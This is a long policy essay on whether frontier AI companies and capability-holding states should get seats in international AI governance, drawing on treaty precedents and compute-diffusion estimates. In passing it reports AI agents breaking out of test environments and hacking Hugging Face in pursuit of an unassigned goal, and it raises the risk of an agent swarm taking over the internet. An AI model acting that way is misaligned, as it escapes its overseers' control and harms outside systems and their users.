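Rules can also protect the companies that help write them. Suppose every new model needs safety tests that cost $50 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on testing one model, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Amodei's June proposal reduces this problem by requiring tests only for models above a threshold of computing power. But a small company would still have to pay for tests once it tried to compete at the frontier, which is when large companies would most want it to bear that cost.

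Giving companies seats would also change the balance between countries. If the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia each had a seat, a body meant to restrain a few powerful actors would have seven American members.

### Four roles for a company

"A seat" could mean any of four roles for a company, and it can hold one without the others.

| Role | What the company does | Example |
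|---|---|---|
| Witness | Reports facts and answers questions | Briefing to the UN Security Council, September 2026 |
| Adviser | Comments on drafts or recommends policy | AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July 2026 |
| Voting member | Helps decide what the rule is | Employers at the International Labour Organization |
| Bearer of duties | Obeys the rule and accepts checks | White House Accord, September 2026 (voluntary) |

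Companies' knowledge and control of their models are good reasons to hear them as witnesses and advisers and to place duties on them, respectively. A company that has to carry out a rule should also be able to explain why a draft won't work. But none of this shows that companies should help decide how strict the rules are.

Some new arrangements blur these roles. The AI for Good Global Commission has about 44 members, and Tanner and colleagues list among them the presidents of several countries and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. But the commission's priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so it has little effect on frontier models.

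On 29 September, the six American companies named above signed the White House Accord, a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Donald Trump called it "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies accepted duties that nobody can enforce in court, and no other government took part, although the companies' models are used around the world. Amodei signed but told reporters that the pact was only "a start".

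### Évian and the Security Council

At the G7 summit in Évian in June, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and the French developer Mistral, along with several start-ups. None of the large companies invited is Chinese. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. The leaders met the executives at a working lunch to discuss regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. The executives did not vote on the summit's declarations, but most countries would envy their access to seven heads of government.

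On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, which France was chairing. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives a full account of their requests. Altman asked for common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks. He also wanted fast, accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share newly found weaknesses.

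Amodei first proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He then asked for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Finally, he wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify other countries of incidents that matter for global security.

Neither Altman nor Anthropic's CEO asked for a vote. Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, understood the executives to be warning that governments could not leave it to them to prevent a disaster, and he agreed (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week before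 the meeting, after their leaders called for a slower pace.

The third executive to speak was Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform where people share open models. According to the Center on International Cooperation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of the company's test environments in July and hacked the platform. Delangue wanted to require companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He also called for wider use of open-source AI, which would be good for Hugging Face's business, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

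The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, rejected new global governance at the same meeting. Even if both companies had held permanent seats on the Council, they might not have brought their government into an agreement.

### Pacing the frontier

The executives' appeal followed one from their staff. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures. They argue that AI may soon automate much of AI research, and that progress could then move too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development, though they do not yet call for a slowdown.

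The request concerns everyone but goes to one government. Even some insiders from other countries look first to the US government. Christian Ryan, who works at Anthropic, commented that "as a foreign national" he saw a US-backed effort as existential.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and argued that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors. And the attack on Hugging Face had shown agents pursuing a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

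1. **Companies.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this step alone.
2. **Democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help with some forms of coordination that are legally difficult.
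3. **The world.** The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not insist on this order. If governments followed it, companies would be negotiating parties at the second step, and China would join only at the third.

That delay would limit how much time the plan could gain. Suppose companies in democracies are eight months ahead of their Chinese rivals and halve their pace, while the rivals continue at full speed. The rivals catch up after 16 months, during which the leaders make eight months' worth of progress, so the slowdown gains eight months. If the leaders stopped completely, the rivals would catch up after eight months, and the gain would be the same. The leaders cannot gain more time than their original lead unless they are willing to fall behind or something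 slows their rivals too.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". He would need China's agreement to get both the extra time and the lead, unless that lead is already longer than a year or chip controls slow China down.

### Karpf's reply

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace. He believes Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. But he thinks every step of the plan benefits Anthropic, which could revise its promises once they got in the way. Anthropic had not postponed its share sale despite its worry about the risks.

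Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic might have the same skills as its engineers but earn a fifth of their pay, and Karpf expects that person to eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic paid evaluators as well as its engineers, they would depend on its money.

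This is convincing as long as Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes. Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei had proposed that the US government be able to block any frontier model, including Anthropic's, if outside tests showed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. He also wants governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Karpf answers that Anthropic already does much of this testing, so a law would burden its rivals more. He may be right, but the law might still make everyone safer. Governments can take a good proposal from a company without letting the company judge whether the proposal is good enough.

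### Who learned of the cryptography weaknesses

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to withstand quantum computers.

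The disclosure is a good test of the companies' claim to a seat, because it involved knowledge that no government had and a danger to every country.

| Who | When they learned | Known influence over the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | In "recent months"; they are withholding the exact dates | Decided with the US government what to disclose and when |
| US government | Promptly after the discoveries, according to the companies | Close consultation with the companies |
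| Britain's cybersecurity agency | By 3 December, from the United States through classified channels | None known |
| Everyone else | A general warning on 2 December and the companies' statement on 5 December | None known |

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) warned operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the warning the same day. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrency prices plunged. The next day, a British official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. When asked who had made it, he said that was a question for the NSA, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin,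 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the Financial Times then named Anthropic and OpenAI, two days before they confirmed their role.

The case for this secrecy is strong. If the companies had told all 193 UN members at once, some government would probably have leaked or used the discovery. The public warning also gave everyone the remedy without describing the attack.

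Other countries still had reasons to want a say. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so the first government to hear of the weaknesses could also exploit them. Earlier notice would have most helped countries that have made little progress in replacing their old systems. Britain was better placed than many, since about 70 percent of its internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

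The companies acted as witnesses when they reported the weaknesses and as advisers when they discussed what to publish. They also made their own decisions, such as restricting access to the findings and adding safeguards to their models. They needed no vote in an international body to do any of this. But they had no secure channel of the kind Altman had requested ten weeks earlier, with an agreed list of who hears first and how long the others must wait. A council of governments could write that list after hearing from the companies and require them to follow it.

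### Employers' votes at the International Labour Organization

Some international rules come from a body in which the regulated parties vote. At the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), each country's government has two votes and its employers and workers have one each, and employers can vote against their own government.

Employers have real influence over new labour conventions but no veto. A convention needs a two-thirds majority, which would be 499 of 748 votes if all 187 members sent full delegations. The 187 employer delegates would need another 63 votes to block it, and the 374 government delegates would need another 125 from employers or workers to pass it. An adopted convention binds only the states that ratify it, so the employers who voted on it take on no direct duty under it.

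Employers have sometimes used their position in the International Labour Organization (ILO) to resist. In 2012 they disputed whether an ILO convention protected the right to strike, and the committee that reviews how countries apply conventions examined no individual cases that year.

The model would be hard to copy for frontier AI because every country has employers, but only a few have frontier developers. Kenya's company delegate might come from a bank or a phone network that buys AI from abroad, and could want the opposite of what OpenAI wants. Including such delegates would make the vote more representative, but they would lack much of the technical knowledge that justified inviting companies. If only frontier developers could vote, most of the company delegates would be American.

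The ILO also balances employers with workers, whose trade unions choose their delegates. AI has no obvious equivalent. Employees of the developers may not be a counterweight to the companies, since the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Amodei himself and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Patients, office workers and people whose data an AI agent has stolen mostly have no organization that could choose a delegate to speak for them about AI.

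### A say inside the companies

Someone who accepts the all-affected principle could use it against the companies' claim. If OpenAI's decisions affect people in Australia and Kenya, perhaps those people deserve a say in them before the company gets a say at the UN.

Anthropic recruited 1,000 people to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and Meta has tried citizens' assemblies. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, doubt that such exercises transfer much power to the public. The company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers, and it can leave out anything that threatens its commercial plans. Anthropic's 1,000 participants were all in the United States, so the exercise left out most of the people Anthropic's decisions affect.

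Cohen and Suzor propose giving outsiders better ways to challenge a company's decisions. They argue that this requires people to be able to organize, power inside the company to be divided, and information to come from sources the company does not control. Anyone with a complaint can bring such a challenge, including a minority whose problem most users would never notice, so it doesn't require a worldwide electorate.

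The attack on Hugging Face shows why affected parties need information. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Hugging Face could hardly have objected to a risk it didn't know about. Releasing the full agent traces, as Delangue requested, would at least let victims and independent experts establish what had happened and press OpenAI to change how it tests. Hugging Face knew who had attacked it, but a hospital in Malawi might never find out whose agent had entered its records. A right to challenge the company would be of little use to the hospital unless the company also had a duty to tell it about the intrusion.

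## Spreading capability and entrenched seats

If governments wrote a treaty in December 2026 that gave seats to states with frontier AI capability, its membership would reflect the AI industry of that month. More states might later learn to build dangerous models while remaining outside the treaty, a process researchers call diffusion. A member might also fall behind but keep its seat, which is entrenchment.

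### How long a small coalition stays sufficient

A small coalition works only while outsiders cannot undo what its members agree, and a simple formula estimates how long that might last. Let D be the compute that a dangerous capability now takes, C the largest training run that any outsider could manage, and g the factor by which the gap between them closes each year. After t years, the gap has shrunk from D/C to D/C divided by gᵗ. An outsider can train the dangerous model once the gap reaches 1, which happens when gᵗ = D/C. Taking logarithms gives:

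t = ln(D/C) / ln(g)

Suppose the dangerous model takes 100 times as much compute as any outsider has. The coalition then has about 3.3 years if g is 4, and 2 years if g is 10.

| Yearly factor g | Years if D/C = 10 | Years if D/C = 100 | Years if D/C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

If the coalition denied outsiders enough chips to cut their largest training run to a tenth of its size, it would gain only 1.7 years with g at 4 and one year with g at 10.

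Two trends make up g. Outsiders buy more and better chips, and developers find methods and data that reduce the compute needed for a given result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, or grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. An older, widely used estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about three a year. Multiplying the two factors gives a g of about 4 for an outsider with a constant budget.

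More recent estimates of the second trend are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the least compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how one averages the results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with a likely range from 2 to 50, though its author says the guess might change from day to day. Across that range, a hundredfold gap could last from 1.2 to 6.6 years, even if outsiders bought no more chips.

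The formula also assumes that outsiders benefit from new methods as much as the leaders do, which may not be true. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If other improvements also work best at large scale, outsiders with few chips will catch up more slowly.

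D is also easy to overestimate. It should be the least compute that would be enough, not the amount the first developer used. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than seven months later. The two models have about the same capability score, yet with g at 10, the formula would have predicted a wait of almost two years. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but xAI probably used far more compute than it needed, and Moonshot could learn from what others had already done.

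The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that a country with little compute would need many years to cancel out a coalition's advantage through better methods alone. This holds only if g is low. At the twentyfold yearly rate predicted in MIRI's post on catch-up progress, a hundredfold gap would close in about a year and a half. To slow this progress, the team's draft treaty would forbid members' citizens to fund, teach or publish banned research anywhere. Such bans could lower g considerably, but nobody has tried them on AI research. The team also expects outsiders' existing chips to wear out, which would reduce C.

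### Reaching a danger level without reaching the frontier

Outsiders can become dangerous without catching up with the leaders. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford any given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the leaders can also do more with their larger budgets, so they tend to stay ahead and encounter new dangers first.

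Suppose a leader's training runs are 100 times as large as an outsider's, and better methods make all compute ten times as productive each year. The outsider will reach the leader's present level of capability, and of danger, in two years. This holds even if the leader quadruples the size of its runs every year while the outsider's stay the same size, although the outsider will then fall further behind the frontier. It will match the leader's model from next year 2.6 years after that model is built, and the following year's model after a lag of 3.2 years.

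A list of the states that host frontier developers could therefore stay accurate and still leave out most of the states able to build something dangerous. How much this matters depends on the danger. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models exploit them. But in biology, an attacker may have the advantage no matter how good the defender's model is.

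Even in software, defenders can be too slow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI places the model six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

### Published weights and rented chips

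The formula estimates when outsiders could train a dangerous model themselves, but they can get one much sooner if a developer publishes the model's weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For hacking ability, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

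The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen. These comparisons also leave out unreleased closed models, such as those that found the weaknesses in internet cryptography.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how small the gap between open-weight and closed models can get. When Moonshot launched it in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier before. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, Kimi matched a score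 on another of the firm's measures that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Moonshot then published the model, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

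Kimi and Ergo come from China and the United States, the two states on every list of capability holders. If those two governments agreed to stop their companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models, they could prevent capability from spreading this way for a while without any other state's agreement. That is a good argument for a small coalition, though outsiders would still be working on their own models.

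The two governments are not cooperating on this, and Washington has instead tried to limit China's compute. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting abroad the chips they could not import. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

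If that is right, the rule could slow diffusion considerably, since much of the world gets its strongest open-weight models from China, but it would not stop diffusion. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that controls on compute may influence when a capability spreads, to whom and for what purpose, but not whether it spreads, and that governments should use the delay to prepare. The rule also gives China a stronger reason to develop its own chips, which would make the country harder to restrict later.

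### Five permanent seats and a date in 1967

The UN Charter, signed in June 1945, gave permanent seats on the Security Council to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Each can veto the Council's substantive decisions. The five got their seats as the main victors of the Second World War, which was still going on in Asia. None had tested a nuclear weapon yet, though people often assume that nuclear weapons earned them their seats.

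Since then, UN membership has grown from 51 to 193 and India has become the world's most populous country, but the same five permanent seats remain. Beijing took over Taipei's seat, and later, in 1991, Russia took over the Soviet Union's. The only enlargement, in 1965, added four elected seats. Under Article 108 of the Charter, an amendment takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it, so each can block its own removal.

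Defenders of the arrangement argue that it kept the strongest states inside the organization. The United States never joined the League of Nations, and Germany, Japan and Italy left it, but none of the five permanent members has left the UN. Defenders also credit the Council with helping to prevent another world war, though nuclear deterrence might explain that just as well. Critics reply that the veto protects its holders when they are the danger. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. On an AI body with the same rules, the United States or China could veto a finding that one of its own companies had broken a training limit.

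The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify, and every other member must forgo nuclear weapons. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, so they could join only by disarming. Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

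Supporters of the treaty point to the countries that never built a bomb. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. American protection probably helped, because it gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own. Critics say the treaty promised negotiations on disarmament, yet the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998.

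The fixed date is unfair, but it removed one reason to race that a list updated as more countries built bombs would have created. A country that first tested a bomb after 1966 could not gain the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state. This protection was incomplete, because in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on civilian nuclear trade, although India still had its weapons and had not joined the treaty.

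### Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping

A cut-off date has already excluded Pakistan once. At the Security Council in September 2026, its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but Jahangir and Hendrix record him adding that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Dar argued that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) also quotes him saying that decisions on uncontrolled AI "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals", because everyone would bear the risks.

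The warning applies to some rules much more than others. MIRI's draft would stop new frontier training in the United States and China as well as in Pakistan, so the two leaders would give up the most, though they would keep control of the chips. The November chip rule restricts Chinese companies but does not limit what American ones may train. It may still make the world safer, but other governments have good reason to see it as gatekeeping. One test for gatekeeping is whether the states that wrote a rule would also have to slow down if everyone else obeyed it.

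A fairer list of members would not satisfy every government outside the leading group. Jahangir and Hendrix quote Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He objects to putting the risks first, no matter who does it.

### Building a model to gain a say

When Washington cut off foreign access to Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO were among those that lost it. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) concludes that mid-sized economies should build frontier models together. It argues that guaranteed access is not enough, because safety also requires a say in how developers train and control their models and how fast they proceed.

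The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that countries that adopt American or Chinese systems become dependent on states that could steal their data or withhold the best models, while countries that avoid those systems may fall behind economically and militarily. It proposes that these countries pool their resources, which might let them escape both problems. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* argues that countries other than the United States and China already have substantial computing infrastructure and most of the world's top researchers.

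It would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, Reed reports, citing an estimate by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment. Europe has about a tenth of the AI computing power of the United States, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey. New techniques let data centres in several countries work on the same training run, but nobody has shown that the most promising ones work at the scale of the largest models.

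Middle powers could also commit fully to either the United States or China in exchange for guaranteed access, which Chatham House considers the most coherent path for many of them. The June order makes that path look riskier because it also covered America's closest allies.

These countries would have one more reason to build if seats went only to capability holders. A partnership that expected $450 billion in benefits from a $500 billion project would not go ahead, but it would if success also brought a seat that its governments valued at $60 billion. Seats would probably change the decision only in close cases like this, because fear of dependence and weakness is the stronger motive. But a partnership might also start building just to improve its bargaining position, and find it hard to stop once it had spent the first $100 billion.

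Excluding these countries could encourage them to build as well. The more a coalition uses its control of chips and models against outsiders, the more an independent supply is worth to them. To weaken that motive, the coalition could guarantee access that no single government could cut off, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that forgo the bomb.

A joint project might improve safety if it replaced several national ones, because inspectors would have fewer places to watch. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey hope that a partnership of democracies would feel less pressure to race than private companies do, but admit it would not favour safety by default. Some versions would also spread the capability faster. An article in the Dhaka Courier proposes an "Airbus for AI", named after the European aircraft maker, that would give its base models away. If those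 models were near the frontier, the project that earned the partners their seats would also give the capability to everyone else.

### Reviews, thresholds and expiry dates

Periodic review is the mildest way to keep a membership list up to date. The UN Charter required members to consider a general review conference by 1955. They agreed in principle to hold one but never have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members do hold a review every five years, but its list of nuclear-weapon states has not changed since 1968.

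Five years would also be too long for AI. Between reviews, the gap between outsiders and a dangerous capability would shrink about a thousandfold if g is 4, and a hundred-thousandfold if g is 10. A yearly review would be more sensible, with an extra one whenever an outsider published a model above an agreed level of danger.

An entry threshold would add members without a vote. For example, any state that hosted a training run above 10²⁵ operations might have to accept inspection. If better methods reduced the compute needed tenfold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 10²³ after two years to cover the same capability. Many more countries would then have companies or universities that could reach it. Eventually, a treaty that began with capability holders would include most UN members.

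If crossing the threshold also brought a vote, a government could gain one by doing a large enough training run. The treaty could instead impose the duties immediately and grant the vote only after several years of clean inspections. A state that stayed below the threshold but accepted inspection could earn a vote the same way. Racing to cross the threshold would then add to a government's obligations without increasing its influence, at least at first.

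A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a set date unless members renew it, so those who want to keep the arrangement have to make the case for it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, in return for promises that included a stronger review process and further steps towards disarmament. Critics argue that the states without nuclear weapons gave up their best leverage. But if those states had let the treaty expire, they would also have lost its limits on their neighbours. An AI treaty could avoid this choice by letting only the special seats expire while the duties continued.

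Removing a member is hardest when that member can block the decision, as at the Security Council. A treaty could bar a state from voting on its own seat, but the United States and China would then want protection against losing their seats over conduct, as South Africa and Russia did in other bodies. The treaty could protect any state with at least 10 percent of the world's AI computing power from removal. By Epoch AI's October estimate, the United States would clear that threshold and China would be right at it, so the two would argue over how many smuggled chips to count. A 5 percent threshold would protect both and probably no other state.

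A state that lost its seat might leave the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that, under its draft treaty, a departing state would have to spend a year helping the others neutralize its large chip clusters, and they could still use force against it later if it raced towards superintelligence. That would be a reasonable demand of a small member, but if the United States left, the remaining members would have to enforce it against the country with most of the world's chips.

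## What each principle implies for catastrophic-risk rules

If the United States left a treaty that limited the training of frontier models, the limit would lose most of its value. If it left a treaty on reporting AI incidents, the other members could still warn one another about attacks on their hospitals and banks. The number of states a rule needs depends on what it requires them to do, so neither principle gives the best membership for every rule.

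### Four kinds of global public good

A global public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett, the economist behind the model of small stable coalitions, sorts these goods by how countries' efforts combine. The last column of the table is based on five hypothetical states that make efforts of 10, 6, 4, 2 and 0.

| Type | What success depends on | Example | Protection for the five states |
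|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest effort | Deflecting an asteroid | 10 |
| Aggregate effort | The sum of all efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | 22 |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating smallpox | 0 |
| Mutual restraint | Whether everyone able to do something harmful refrains | Not testing nuclear weapons | Complete if all refrain, and possibly none if one does not |

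One state can ruin either a weakest-link good or mutual restraint, but only a body that organizes a weakest-link effort must include every state. Smallpox survived until health workers stopped it in Somalia in 1977, however thoroughly Sweden had vaccinated its own people. A ban on nuclear tests, by contrast, requires no work from Somalia, which has no nuclear weapons to test. A body that organizes mutual restraint can therefore leave out states that cannot do what it forbids, for as long as that remains true.

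### Whose compliance four AI rules need

A limit on the pace or scale of training is a case of mutual restraint, and it is the best example in favour of the capability-holder principle. The United States and China have to restrain training, as does any other state where a company could assemble enough chips. A state with no large data centres complies without changing anything. More states will have to take part as training gets cheaper.

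Testing before release combines several types. Devising a good test is a single best effort. If Britain's AI Security Institute worked out how to tell whether a model helps people make pathogens, every other government could use the method. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the UN's scientific panel help develop a common framework for testing frontier models.

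One excellent laboratory cannot test models in every language, though. The panel warned in November, allAfrica reports, that models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that refuses to describe a nerve agent in English might describe one in Hausa, and a tester in London could easily miss it.

Who has to apply the tests depends on how companies release their models. If a model runs only on its company's computers, each additional company that tests makes the world somewhat safer, so safety depends on the companies' combined effort. If companies publish their models' weights, one untested release can reach everyone, and testing becomes a weakest-link problem. Even so, only the few governments with strong developers on their territory need to adopt the rule.

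Incident reporting is mostly an aggregate effort. Suppose an AI agent attacks computers in many countries, and each country has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing. If two countries share their reports, the chance that at least one raises the alarm is 19 percent, rising to 65 percent with 10 countries and 96 percent with 30. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, by Bąk, Sarin and Mak of AI Safety Asia (2026), argues that a regulator that cannot evaluate a frontier model creates a detection problem for everyone, not only for its own country.

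However, many near misses never leave a developer's own systems, so hospitals cannot detect them. A reporting rule therefore needs developers and their governments to provide warnings before an attack, and as many other states as possible to provide them afterward.

Preventing weapons misuse comes closest to a weakest-link problem. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen could download a model from one country and order materials from another with lax checks. If each of the 193 UN members had an independent 99 percent chance of closing its gaps, the chance that all of them did would be about 14 percent. Near-universal compliance is still worth having, because an attacker may not find the gaps that remain. Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge from their models, which requires the cooperation of far fewer states.

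In 2004 the fifteen members of the UN Security Council adopted a rule of this kind, Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. Some governments objected that the Council was legislating for everyone else, and states have carried out the resolution unevenly. A small body can write a weakest-link rule, but enforcing it still depends on customs officers and laboratory inspectors in countries that had no vote.

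### What each body would probably decide

| Rule | Who bears the risk | Who bears the cost | Likely choice of capability holders alone | Likely choice of all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Everyone | Frontier companies, and anyone who would have gained from faster progress | No limit, or one that leaves room for their next models | A general call for restraint, with demands for access |
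| Testing before release | Users first, and everyone if the model is dangerous enough | Developers, above all small ones | Shared methods, with each state judging its own companies | Mandatory independent tests, with money for local testing |
| Incident reporting | The next victims, in any country | Companies that fear embarrassment, and governments that prefer secrecy | A private channel | Reports to all members |
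| Prevention of weapons misuse | Everyone, and most of all people with few hospitals | Laboratories, suppliers and governments that must check them | A ban, with export controls | A ban, with aid and a promise of peaceful access |

These predictions rest on a short record. The US-China dialogue has produced a private incident channel but no public limit on training, and the White House accord was voluntary. The industry is divided, though. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX want a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. A government that consulted its companies could therefore find support for either policy.

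Wide forums have tended to produce agreements that impose no duties. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration of the New Delhi AI summit. It called for secure and trustworthy AI but contained no concrete commitment to regulate it, according to eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The Biological Weapons Convention does impose a legal ban, and nearly every state has joined it, but it has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

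Campaigners have asked for more than either kind of body has delivered. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI by the end of 2026. By early December, they had not reached such an agreement.

### The claim of people who may die

Guterres said at the Bridgetown summit that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). When the exposure includes a risk of death, there is a stronger argument for giving those countries a voice than the general all-affected principle.

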